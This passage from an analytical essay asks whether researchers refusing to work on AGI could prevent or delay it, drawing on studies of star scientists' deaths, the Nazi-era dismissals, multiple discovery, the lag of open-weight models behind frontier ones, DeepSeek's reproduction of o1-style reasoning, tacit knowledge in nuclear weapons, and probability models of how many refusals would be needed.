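Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this by following whole subfields. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, software found other papers on closely related subjects, and each of these small clusters counted as a subfield. They compared the stars' 3,076 subfields with about 31,000 similar ones whose stars were still alive. (The counts leave out the stars' own papers.)

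| Papers in the subfield | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| By the star's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| Everyone else, least-cited quarter of papers | −3% |
| Everyone else, from the top 25% to the top 5% | +13% |
| Everyone else, from the top 5% to the top 1% | +26% |
| Everyone else, top 1% | +38% |
| All papers | +5.2% |

Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers before the star's death. In a subfield with 100 papers, they would write about two fewer, while other people would write nearly eight more. A star's death can therefore sharply reduce collaborators' output and still leave the subfield publishing as much as before. The overall rise of 5.2% is too imprecise to show a real increase, since the statistical range runs from a fall of under 1% to a rise of about 11%, but a large overall decline is very unlikely.

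The new papers came mostly from scientists who had worked in other fields and who applied outside ideas to the subfield's central topics. The number of papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that did cite it showed no clear change. The star's death therefore changed the subfield's direction more than its pace.

Outsiders seem to have stayed away while the star was alive because they didn't want to challenge a leading figure. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars used funding or journals to keep people out, and stars rarely sat on the committees that awarded grants. After a star died, outsiders' new work appeared mainly in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist, and there was less of it where the star's collaborators controlled access to funding or journals.

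So the concentration view seems right that a star strongly influences what other people work on, but the subfields did not need that star to keep going. Some may even have done better afterwards, judging by the increase in highly cited papers.

There are a few reasons not to conclude more than this. The study leaves out the loss of the star's own papers. The outsiders' old fields may also have lost roughly what the star's field gained, so science as a whole could have slowed slightly without any sign of it in these figures. Papers and citations are also imperfect measures of discovery.

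The study also can't show what would happen if half of the elite stopped work in the same year. The stars died one at a time, and each death left many others of similar ability in an elite of about 13,000 people, roughly 5% of the scientists in their field.

### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

The Nazi government removed many scientists at once when it began dismissing Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities in April 1933. They included the mathematicians Emmy Noether and Richard Courant at Göttingen, then one of the best places in the world to study mathematics. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings.

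*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) used both events to compare the value of scientists and their facilities. It covers physics, chemistry and mathematics departments, some of which lost many people or buildings while others lost few. Losing 10% of its scientific talent lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and output remained lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments later recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more harm than dismissing others.

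A standard deviation here measures how much output varies between departments, so these figures can't be converted into a percentage of German science without more information. They do show that talent was much harder to replace than buildings.

Waldinger's finding can be reconciled with the study of subfields because he measured the output of individual departments. When a department loses its stars, scientists elsewhere can take up their problems, but that work doesn't count towards the department's output. German universities also had trouble recruiting replacements, because few good foreign scientists wanted to move to Nazi Germany and the stars who might have trained the next generation had gone.

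Many of the dismissed scientists carried on elsewhere. In a 2014 paper, Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger estimated that American patenting rose by 31% in the German Jewish émigrés' fields of chemistry. The United States gained part of what Germany lost, much as researchers who left OpenAI for its competitors kept contributing to the frontier. A researcher who refuses to work on AGI at all is more like one of the scientists who died. The dismissals are still the best evidence here about losing many researchers at once, and they suggest that an institution may take decades to recover, even if the wider field recovers sooner.

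### Multiple discovery

Scientists often reach the same result independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made separately. They argued that inventions become more or less inevitable once a culture has the knowledge and tools they require.

If several people are working towards a result, losing one of them delays it only until the next person gets there. Charles Darwin worked out natural selection in 1838 but didn't publish it. In February 1858 Alfred Russel Wallis, collecting specimens in what is now Indonesia, reached much the same theory and sent Darwin an essay about it. Friends of Darwin arranged for a London scientific society to hear papers by both men on 1 July 1858.

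If Darwin had died in 1837, Wallace would have been the first to think of natural selection, twenty years later than Darwin did, but the public would have heard of it at about the same time. If Wallace had died instead, Darwin would probably have published within a few years, since he was already writing a long book about the theory. *On the Origin of Species*, which Darwin published in November 1859, contained evidence he had spent two decades collecting, and Wallace had nothing comparable ready. Without Darwin, the theory might therefore have taken many more years to win acceptance.

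Darwin's long silence also shows what one person can achieve by holding back a result. It kept the theory from the public for almost twenty years, for as long as nobody else had found it and got people to listen. He could do nothing to extend the delay once Wallis's essay arrived. (Darwin wasn't trying to suppress the theory, of course.)

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported 264 cases of multiple discovery. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and the rest had more, up to nine. He thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that people often fail to notice it because a scientist who reads that someone else has solved a problem usually stops working on it.

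Merton still thought great scientists mattered. In his account, a genius does the work of many other scientists, each of whom could have made one or two of the same discoveries. He used the physicist Lord Kelvin as an example. In about 400 of Kelvin's papers, Merton found at least 32 results that some 30 other scientists had also reached between them, some of them famous and others hardly known. Losing Kelvin would have delayed a great many results by a little each, which doesn't perfectly fit either the view that a few top researchers set the pace or the view that many ordinary ones do. A field with many scientists like Kelvin would slow down noticeably without them, but almost none of its discoveries would depend on any one of them.

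Lists of multiple discoveries leave out everything discovered only once. Without its discoverer, such a result might have gone unfound for fifty years, or three other people might have finished it the following month. The historical record usually looks the same in both cases, because the others stop once the first person publishes.

Merton's list of multiple discoveries is good evidence that scientists are often replaceable, but we can't use it to work out how often. It omits discoveries made by one person, so we have to estimate their number. If discoverers turned up at random, following the Poisson distribution, his 179 double discoveries and 51 triple ones would imply about 420 made by one person, which would be most discoveries. But the same calculation predicts fewer than one case with six or more discoverers, and Merton found eleven. Some discoveries were evidently much easier to reach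 than others, and the easy ones are over-represented in any list like this. Historians also disagree about when two results are similar enough to count as the same discovery.

The discoveries on such lists may also be the wrong ones for judging whether refusal could work. A researcher who wants to delay AGI would care most about steps that only one or two people can see. If such steps exist, they are the hardest to find in the historical record.

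### Why progress takes more researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, examines several cases of steady progress, including the original Moore's Law. For decades, manufacturers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bloom and colleagues estimated how many researchers this took by dividing semiconductor companies' total research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

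The eighteenfold increase was spread over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 14% more researchers than the one before. That is a much smaller increase than in the economy as a whole, where, as described earlier, each doubling of technology takes 8.6 times as many as the last. Chip-makers needed eighteen times as many researchers because the doublings came so often.

At λ = 0.4, 18 times as many researchers would get only about 3.2 times as much done. The problems themselves would then be about three times as hard, rather than 18 times, and most of the increase in researchers would be due to the parallelisation penalty.

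This also complicates Yudkowsky's law, which partly depends on computing getting cheaper. To keep lowering the price, manufacturers have had to employ more and more chip-making specialists, few of whom could build an AGI themselves.

Bloom and colleagues measured how much research was done, not how able the researchers had to be. "The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'", a 2009 paper by the economist Benjamin Jones, comes closer to that question. He argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study longer or specialize more narrowly, but narrower experts need to work in larger teams.

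Jones found all three changes in data on American inventors. Over time, inventors got their first patent later in life, more of them stayed in one area, and their teams grew. Inventors also specialised and teamed up more in areas with more to learn. But age at first invention varied little between areas, which suggests that inventors in difficult areas specialised more instead of training for longer.

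The burden of knowledge usually raises the advance threshold for one person working alone. A modern Newton would have far more to learn before reaching the frontier, so lone geniuses become rarer. The threshold may rise much more slowly for a team, because no member has to know everything, and the team doesn't necessarily have to be exceptional. Many people of ordinary ability could together make an advance that none of them could make alone, if each knew one part well and somebody coordinated the work.

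But specialisation may create small groups that a project cannot do without. If a step requires experts in five subjects, and 10,000 people know four of them but only 30 know the fifth, the shortage of experts in the fifth could delay the step, even if those 30 are no cleverer than anyone else. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly other people could learn the fifth subject.

### How far these results carry over to AI

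Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results on deaths to fields structured differently. Life scientists mostly work in small, nearly independent subfields, which an outsider with an ordinary laboratory can enter. They contrast this with particle physics, where the equipment is so expensive that one or a few enormous teams may make up the whole field.

Frontier AI now looks more like particle physics. An outsider with a promising idea for training large models needs thousands of chips to test it at full scale, so fewer people can replace a star who leaves. But frontier laboratories employ many researchers who already have access to chips, and some of them may have held back ideas that a senior colleague disliked. AI research that needs only a few chips is probably more like biology. The NanoGPT speedrun, for example, continued without much trouble after its most productive contestant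 stopped setting records.

Waldinger's comparison of people and facilities needs even more care when applied to AI. In the 1930s, many physicists and chemists could do good work with modest equipment, and mathematicians needed almost none. A frontier laboratory that lost a tenth of its chips would lose part of what it uses to test every idea, so I would not expect its people to matter so much more than its equipment. The long recovery of the German departments also reflects a dictatorship and a war, which AI companies have not faced.

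Multiple discovery probably carries over better to AI, because AI researchers share many methods and problems. Several people independently worked out versions of backpropagation between 1970 and the mid-1980s. In December 2013, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling released a paper on the variational autoencoder, a type of network that can learn to generate images. A group at DeepMind released essentially the same idea less than a month later, so the field would have lost only a few weeks if Kingma and Welling had never worked on it. However, AI has the same selection problem as other sciences, and we can't infer much from a pair of similar papers about how long we would have waited for the Transformer.

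Chip-making is a useful comparison for the steady part of AI progress, in which laboratories pursue a measurable goal through many improvements. Both chip-making and the earlier rough calibration for AI algorithms suggest that research effort will have to keep growing, though the rates may differ. The burden of knowledge seems lighter in AI than in older sciences, at least for now. An undergraduate intern could help invent the Transformer in 2017 partly because the field had recently abandoned many old methods, which newcomers no longer had to learn. Newcomers will have more to learn if AI researchers keep building on today's methods for several decades, but another change of approach could make much of that knowledge unnecessary.

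## How fast frontier knowledge reaches others

Laboratories rarely keep an advance to themselves for long. Others read about the work, hire someone who took part in it, or download the resulting model, and cheaper computing lets more of them use what they learn. These four channels largely determine how fast the reproduction threshold falls, and some may also lower the advance threshold.

### Publication, staff, models and computing

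Publication can lower both thresholds, because a good paper explains how to repeat a result and gives other researchers something to build on. Even an incomplete account helps. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, knowing only some high-level details of its design. By one measure of accuracy, their program scored about 80% on the contest's proteins, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. The team released it the same day DeepMind published its full method.

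Staff who change jobs bring know-how that papers leave out, such as which problems in a large training run are serious. This mostly lowers the reproduction threshold for their new employer. It could also lower the advance threshold if newcomers combine their knowledge with their new colleagues' ideas. But people also move towards the leading companies, and Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

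An open-weight model lets people use a capability without knowing how to build it. Researchers can also study and modify the model, so a small team with a new training method can test that method without first paying to train a large model. This lowers the advance threshold for research that builds on existing models, but lowers it much less for research that needs a new, larger one.

Some abilities of closed models spread too, because competitors can train their own models on the outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) this way, whereas DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to train smaller models to reason like its own R1. The results depend on the size of the smaller model. R1 scored 79.8%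 on a mathematics contest, and the smaller models scored between 28.9% and 72.6%, with the smallest doing worst. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a company needs several-fold, but not tenfold.

Cheaper computing makes frontier results easier to reproduce for anyone short of money. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* finds that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. Cheaper chips also let outsiders run more experiments, which could help them make advances. However, the leading laboratories can buy the same chips, so a competitor with a tenth of their budget still runs about a tenth as many experiments.

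### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by comparing the best open-weight model with earlier frontier models. If *O*(*t*) is the score of the best open-weight model on day *t*, and *F*(*s*) is the best score that any model had reached by day *s*, the lag is

$$L(t) = t - \max\{s : F(s) < O(t)\}$$

This means finding the last day on which the frontier was still below today's best open-weight model and counting the days since then. Epoch AI did this for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using its Capabilities Index, and averaged the results. Because the scores are uncertain, it resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if that model beat the older frontier model in at least 5% of the samples.

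The average lag was four months by this rule, and six if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be higher. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which frontier models gain in six to seven months at the index's recent rate of 14 or 15 points a year, so six months is probably the better estimate.

The newest figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a different index and ignores uncertainty in the scores. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released a closed model with a similar score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The measured lag therefore depends a good deal on the date chosen, which is a reason to prefer averages.

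Britain's AI Security Institute measures how well models can attack computer systems. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a four-month-old closed model on 70 short tasks and one nearly seven months old on longer simulated attacks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* updated the estimate for cyber capabilities using a newer Z.ai model. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's V4 with leading American models on nine benchmarks in five fields.

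| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Another combined index | 3 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 only | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's figure for cyber has fallen from the 6 to 10 months its internal tests found through most of 2025. Epoch AI's general figure has risen slightly from its average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

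The shorter estimates are probably too low. Developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily for public benchmarks, so the models do worse on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight, which is also what CAISI found using a set of tests that included two non-public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, so comparisons of released models leave those out.

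The choice of benchmark can change the answer even more. By Raschka's measure, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, finds that it was the first open-weight model to match GPT-4, which OpenAI had released more than a year earlier.

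A lag measured in months may also hide tasks that the open-weight model can't do at all. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, the best models achieved the most serious kind of breach about 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did.

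These figures measure how long it takes some well-equipped company to catch up and publish its model. Almost anyone who can rent enough chips can then use the capability. But the figures don't measure how many people could have built the model, which may still be a small number.

### The cost of matching a fixed capability

Estimates of how fast it becomes cheaper to match an old result differ enormously, partly because they measure different costs.

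| What gets cheaper | Fall per year | Time to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small model, from the NanoGPT record (Gundlach) | 1.6 times | 9.8 years |
| Training a language model, lower estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' tables | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| Training a language model, higher estimate in the same tables | 10 times | 2 years |
| Running a model of fixed ability, from a 2025 Epoch AI study of prices | 9 to 900 times, depending on the task | 2.1 years to 8 months |

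The prices in the last row fall fastest, but they are weak evidence of who could train a model. They also reflect profit margins and competition. The price gap between matched models varied widely in AISI's cyber tests. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost about two-fifths as much as the closed model it matched, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much as its closed counterpart.

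Training compute is a better guide to the reproduction threshold, but individual comparisons still give different results. According to data Epoch AI published with its estimate of the lag, DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 with less than a sixth of the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-4 about 21 months earlier. V3 was the better model, so the saving was at least 2.8-fold a year. In the same data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the compute. That would be a saving of around 170-fold a year. The figure for GPT-5's compute is speculative, but the two rates would still differ greatly even if it were several times too high.

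Companies close behind the frontier seem to catch up faster than general improvements in algorithms would allow. If costs fell threefold a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would take about two years to match today's frontier, but the measured lag is four to eight months. Distillation and copied methods could explain much of the difference, and tuning for benchmarks probably explains some of it. This is evidence for the distributed view for reproducing results, though the companies still needed the leaders to produce them first.

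### How DeepSeek followed o1

OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024. It said it had taught the model to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that o1's scores kept rising with more of this training and more time to think. However, OpenAI gave no details of the training method or data. It showed only a few examples of o1's full reasoning and otherwise hid it from users, partly for competitive reasons.

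DeepSeek released a public preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later and followed with R1's weights on 20 January 2025. Raschka measured R1's lag at 130 days.

DeepSeek therefore knew that reinforcement learning worked and that more of it helped, but had to work out how to do it. The method described in its R1 paper is surprisingly simple. The company gave its V3 model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct answers. An experimental version trained this way, without worked examples to imitate, improved from 15.6% to 71% on a difficult school mathematics contest. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 the researchers trained the model on some carefully chosen examples before the reinforcement learning.

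DeepSeek also tried two more complicated methods, which many outsiders had suspected were behind o1. One scored each step of the reasoning, and the other searched through partial solutions, somewhat as a chess program searches through moves. DeepSeek couldn't make either work well enough at scale, so even catching up took some research taste. The team also had a head start, having published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI previewed o1.

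DeepSeek had much less compute than OpenAI but far more than most researchers. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had adapted to meet American export rules, using 2.8 million chip-hours that would cost about $5.6 million to rent. It later said the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000. Neither figure includes salaries, failed experiments or the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had reportedly acquired about 10,000 older Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is a guess. It also thinks many claims about R1's low cost are overstated.

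OpenAI claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied doing this deliberately, but said that the web pages in V3's training data might include such outputs. They could have made V3 a better starting point for R1, but they are less likely to have taught R1 to reason, because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning.

The 130 days may understate how long the knowledge took to spread. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI staff were excited about a project on mathematical reasoning, which many people now consider a forerunner of o1. R1 came 14 months after that report. But Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the basic method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, what a frontier laboratory mainly lacked was the knowledge of which approach to try.

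Whether R1 caught up is also debatable. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls it the first really capable open reasoning model but says it "did not actually catch up". Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, go further, claiming that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. This must be an exaggeration, since many companies adopted it, but R1 was certainly stronger on contest problems than on long practical tasks.

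Repeating the result became much easier once R1's method and weights were public. Within weeks, graduate students at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in a simple number game for about $30. In February 2025, a group that included Stanford researchers trained an open-weight model on 1,000 worked examples collected from one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model, s1, beat o1-preview on contest mathematics. It wouldn't have matched o1-preview on everything, and the students relied on models that had cost other people millions of dollars. Still, five months after OpenAI's announcement, a few students could repeat a part of its achievement that nobody outside a handful of companies could have repeated in September.

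### Whether DeepSeek's researchers are ordinary

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that there were no mysterious geniuses behind its V2 model. He described the team as new graduates of top universities, doctoral students close to finishing, and people a few years out of university, and said none of them had returned from abroad. He added that if the world's 50 best researchers weren't in China, perhaps DeepSeek could train such people itself.

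In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution checked the careers of the researchers who wrote five DeepSeek papers. More than half of the roughly 200 whose histories they could trace had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Many of the researchers had well-cited publications, so they were not all beginners.

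DeepSeek's researchers are not ordinary people in the everyday sense. The company recruits heavily from Tsinghua and Peking universities, which together admit fewer than one in a thousand of those who take China's university entrance exam, and it hires only a few of their graduates. It selects for ability at least as strictly as the AGI conferences that Yudkowsky attended in 2008, and probably much more so.

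The concentration view is about a few dozen exceptional researchers, while Chinese universities produce thousands of excellent graduates every year. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at DeepSeek earn between $100,000 and $200,000 a year, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both figures are far below the tens of millions that top researchers earn. If a company can follow the frontier by hiring good graduates and training them well, it doesn't need the few researchers everyone else is trying to hire.

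I would therefore count DeepSeek's staff as ordinary by the standard of frontier research, but not of the wider field. The case is good evidence that a laboratory can follow closely without famous researchers. It is weaker evidence that the same people would have invented o1's approach, since they began their main effort knowing that it worked. People who have written a successful paper are also a biased sample, because some of them may turn out to be exceptional researchers whom nobody had yet noticed.

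### Tacit knowledge and nuclear weapons

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that written information isn't enough to build nuclear weapons. American weapons designers told them in interviews that they relied on judgement gained from experience and from older colleagues. Computer models couldn't predict everything, so designers had to know when to trust them. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if every designer retired without training a successor, the bomb would in an important sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted one later would have to reinvent part of the work.

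They also pointed to how long other countries took to build a bomb. The United States needed about three years from the start of the Manhattan Project in 1942 to its first test in 1945. The Soviet Union needed four years from the start of its full-scale programme, despite having detailed information from spies. Britain took more than five from its decision to build a bomb, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union and Britain both knew that a bomb was possible, but they also had to build factories to produce the materials, so tacit knowledge can't account for the whole delay.

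The Nth Country Experiment seems to point the other way. In 1964 the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore wanted to know whether a country with few resources could design a bomb from public information. It hired physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and gave them no access to secrets. Two started the project, and a third joined when one left. After about two and a half years, they produced a paper design that the laboratory's experts considered credible.

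This striking result covers only part of the task. The physicists didn't have to obtain materials, manufacture anything or persuade a government to pay. Experts judged that their design would have worked, but nobody built or tested it. The physicists could also describe experiments they wanted to run, and the laboratory's specialists would calculate the results for them. A new weapons programme would have had to work those out for itself. And new physics PhDs were already a very small part of the population.

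The two studies can both be right, because making a weapon can be much harder than designing one. The experiment suggests that able newcomers could recover the explicit part of the knowledge from published sources, at least for a basic design. MacKenzie and Spinardi were mostly concerned with turning a design into a weapon that its makers could rely on, which depends more on hands-on experience.

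AI is probably easier to copy than nuclear weapons because so much of the work is software. A good program runs the same for a beginner as for its author, and a downloaded open-weight model is an exact copy of the original. Tacit knowledge matters more when a company trains a new model on a large scale, where staff must decide which small experiments to trust and what to do when the run goes wrong. But even there, engineers keep turning their experience into tools that others can use, as Meta's Llama runs showed.

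### AI help for laboratory novices

AI systems might weaken the barrier of tacit knowledge by answering a beginner's questions as a patient expert would. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that models now outperform people with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work and writing protocols. But those tests measure the quality of the advice, not whether a novice can carry it out.

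In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In a real laboratory, the participants attempted a series of practical tasks modelled on the work of virus researchers. The main outcome was completion of the core set of tasks, which 5.2% of those with AI help achieved, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

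The difference is almost certainly chance, because the percentages represent four successes in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, a rough calculation gives a 95% range from a fall of almost four-fifths in the success rate to nearly a threefold rise. The trial is therefore evidence against the idea that AI had made this work easy for beginners, but it can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

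Some of the secondary results were more favourable to AI. The group with AI help did better on four of the five tasks, and its members tended to get further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty range included no benefit. They ran this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

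For the Moore's Law of Mad Science, the trial is a reason not to assume that a better adviser lowers the skill requirement by as much as its test scores rise. More than nine in ten participants failed whichever kind of help they had, so hands-on skill was still a barrier. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. It also did not test whether the requirement would fall for a trained biologist, or for a novice with a year to practise.

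It is even less informative about work done entirely on a computer, where an AI system can do the task itself. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. The people running it were experts, so this doesn't show what a beginner could do, but no step required manual skill. Apart from the machines and money it requires, building AI is much more like this than like growing cells.

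### Secrecy and the cost of training

Laboratories have good commercial reasons to slow the spread of what they know. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* claims that the leading companies keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which reports on work by the analyst firm RedMonk, the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights has also grown, and the reasons for it have become more commercial. Meta released Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, released Llama 3.1's 96 days after announcing it, and kept Muse Spark closed.

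A company can keep a training recipe secret more easily than it can hide the fact that something works. When it sells access to a new model, it shows competitors what is possible and gives them outputs to train on. Keeping the model for its own use would avoid this, but the company would lose the revenue that pays for the next one. Staff can also leave, taking with them their knowledge of which experiments failed.

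Secrecy and a shortage of compute together seem to have delayed followers by months rather than years. Epoch AI finds that American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed them by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. The lag might grow if leading companies stopped selling their best models, which would make distillation much harder.

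Copying also takes time and money, even when the methods are known. According to Epoch AI, a company that learned a competitor's methods on the day of release might still need three months to train its own model. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have a lot to work out themselves.

Cost is a more serious barrier for anyone who wants to go first. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Suppose a frontier run costs $100 million today, frontier costs keep growing at that rate, and the cost of matching an old result keeps falling threefold a year. In three years, repeating today's model would cost about $4 million, which many universities and small companies could afford. A new frontier model would cost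 about $1.4 billion, which only a government or the owners of a few very large companies could approve.

A new method could change this if it took little compute to test. The Transformer's inventors, for example, needed only eight chips to show that it worked. But the inventors of a new method would still have to persuade somebody to pay for a full-scale test.

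## How many people would have to refuse

Refusing to work on a step towards AGI prevents that step only if too few willing people are left to take it. A small model shows how quickly this gets harder as the refusal pool grows. Suppose that *N* people are able to do the work, that it takes *k* of them, and that each refuses with probability *r*, whatever the others decide. The chance that enough of them remain willing is

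$$P(\text{enough willing}) = \sum_{j=k}^{N} \binom{N}{j}(1-r)^{j}\,r^{N-j}$$

If the work takes five people and each candidate has a 90% chance of refusing, a pool of 12 candidates has only a 0.4% chance of supplying the five, while a pool of 100 has a 98% chance.

| People able to do the work | Chance that at least five are willing, at *r* = 90% | *r* needed for a 95% chance of stopping the work |
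|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.4% | 82% |
| 30 | 18% | 93% |
| 100 | 98% | 98% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 99.8% |

In every row, whether the pool has 12 people or 1,000, the 95% chance requires that only about two of them be willing on average. Under Yudkowsky's law, the minimum IQ would fall from 160 to 150 in 15 years. That would enlarge a pool of 12 to about 160 people and raise the necessary refusal probability from 82% to almost 99%.

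The result also depends on *k*. Stopping the work takes *N* − *k* + 1 refusals, which is 96 out of 100 when *k* is five and 41 when *k* is 60. If one person were enough to do the work, everybody would have to refuse. At *r* = 90%, that would happen 28% of the time in a pool of 12 and about once in 38,000 times in a pool of 100.

Nobody knows *N* or *k* for AGI. A laboratory could probably manage without most of the people who work on a frontier model, so *k* may be far below the headcount. The calculation should also include the people who approve the spending. If ten organisations could afford a billion-dollar training run and each independently had a 90% chance of declining, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one went ahead.

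### When people decide together

The weakest part of the model is the assumption that people decide separately. Researchers at the same laboratory hear the same arguments, own shares in the same company and answer to the same government, so they tend to refuse or carry on together.

Suppose a norm against the work has an even chance of taking hold. Each person has a 99% chance of refusing if it does and an 81% chance if it doesn't. The average is still 90%, but the chance that a pool of 100 supplies five willing people falls from 98% to about 50%. For a pool of 12, the chance rises from 0.4% to 3%. A shared influence therefore makes refusal more likely to stop the work in cases where it would otherwise probably fail, but less likely in cases where it would otherwise probably succeed.

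Pay is one such influence. Guggenheim (2026) writes in *AI & Tech Brief* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic will soon be billionaires or decamillionaires. Employees who can't yet sell their shares have a strong reason to stay, but once they have sold them, they can easily afford to leave.

Governments can ban a kind of work, which makes everyone more likely to refuse it, or they can pressure those who refuse. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist as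 well. They evidently saw that Anthropic's refusal would achieve little unless its competitors joined it, because the Pentagon needed only one willing supplier.

### Delay without prevention

Researchers who refuse to work on AGI can slow the field even if they can't stop it. Nobody has measured λ in the production function for frontier AI, but if it were 0.4, to take an illustrative value, losing half of the effective labour would cut the rate of progress by about 24%. Losing the people who supplied 80% of it would cut the rate by about 47%. Ten years of work would then take about 13 years in the first case and 19 in the second.

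To halve the pace, the people who refused would have to account for 82% of the effective labour at λ = 0.4, or 60% at λ = 0.75. That means most of the researchers in the field on the distributed view, but it might mean a few dozen on the concentration view.

These delays assume that nobody replaces the people who leave. If the field lost half of its effective labour for one year and then fully recovered, it would end up only about three months behind. Losing 80% for a year would put it nearly six months behind. Both figures are for algorithms alone.

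### Unanimous, majoritarian and local strategies

In the chapter that contains the Moore's Law of Mad Science, Yudkowsky sorts strategies for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as a country's voters, to act in a particular way. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to complete a specific task.

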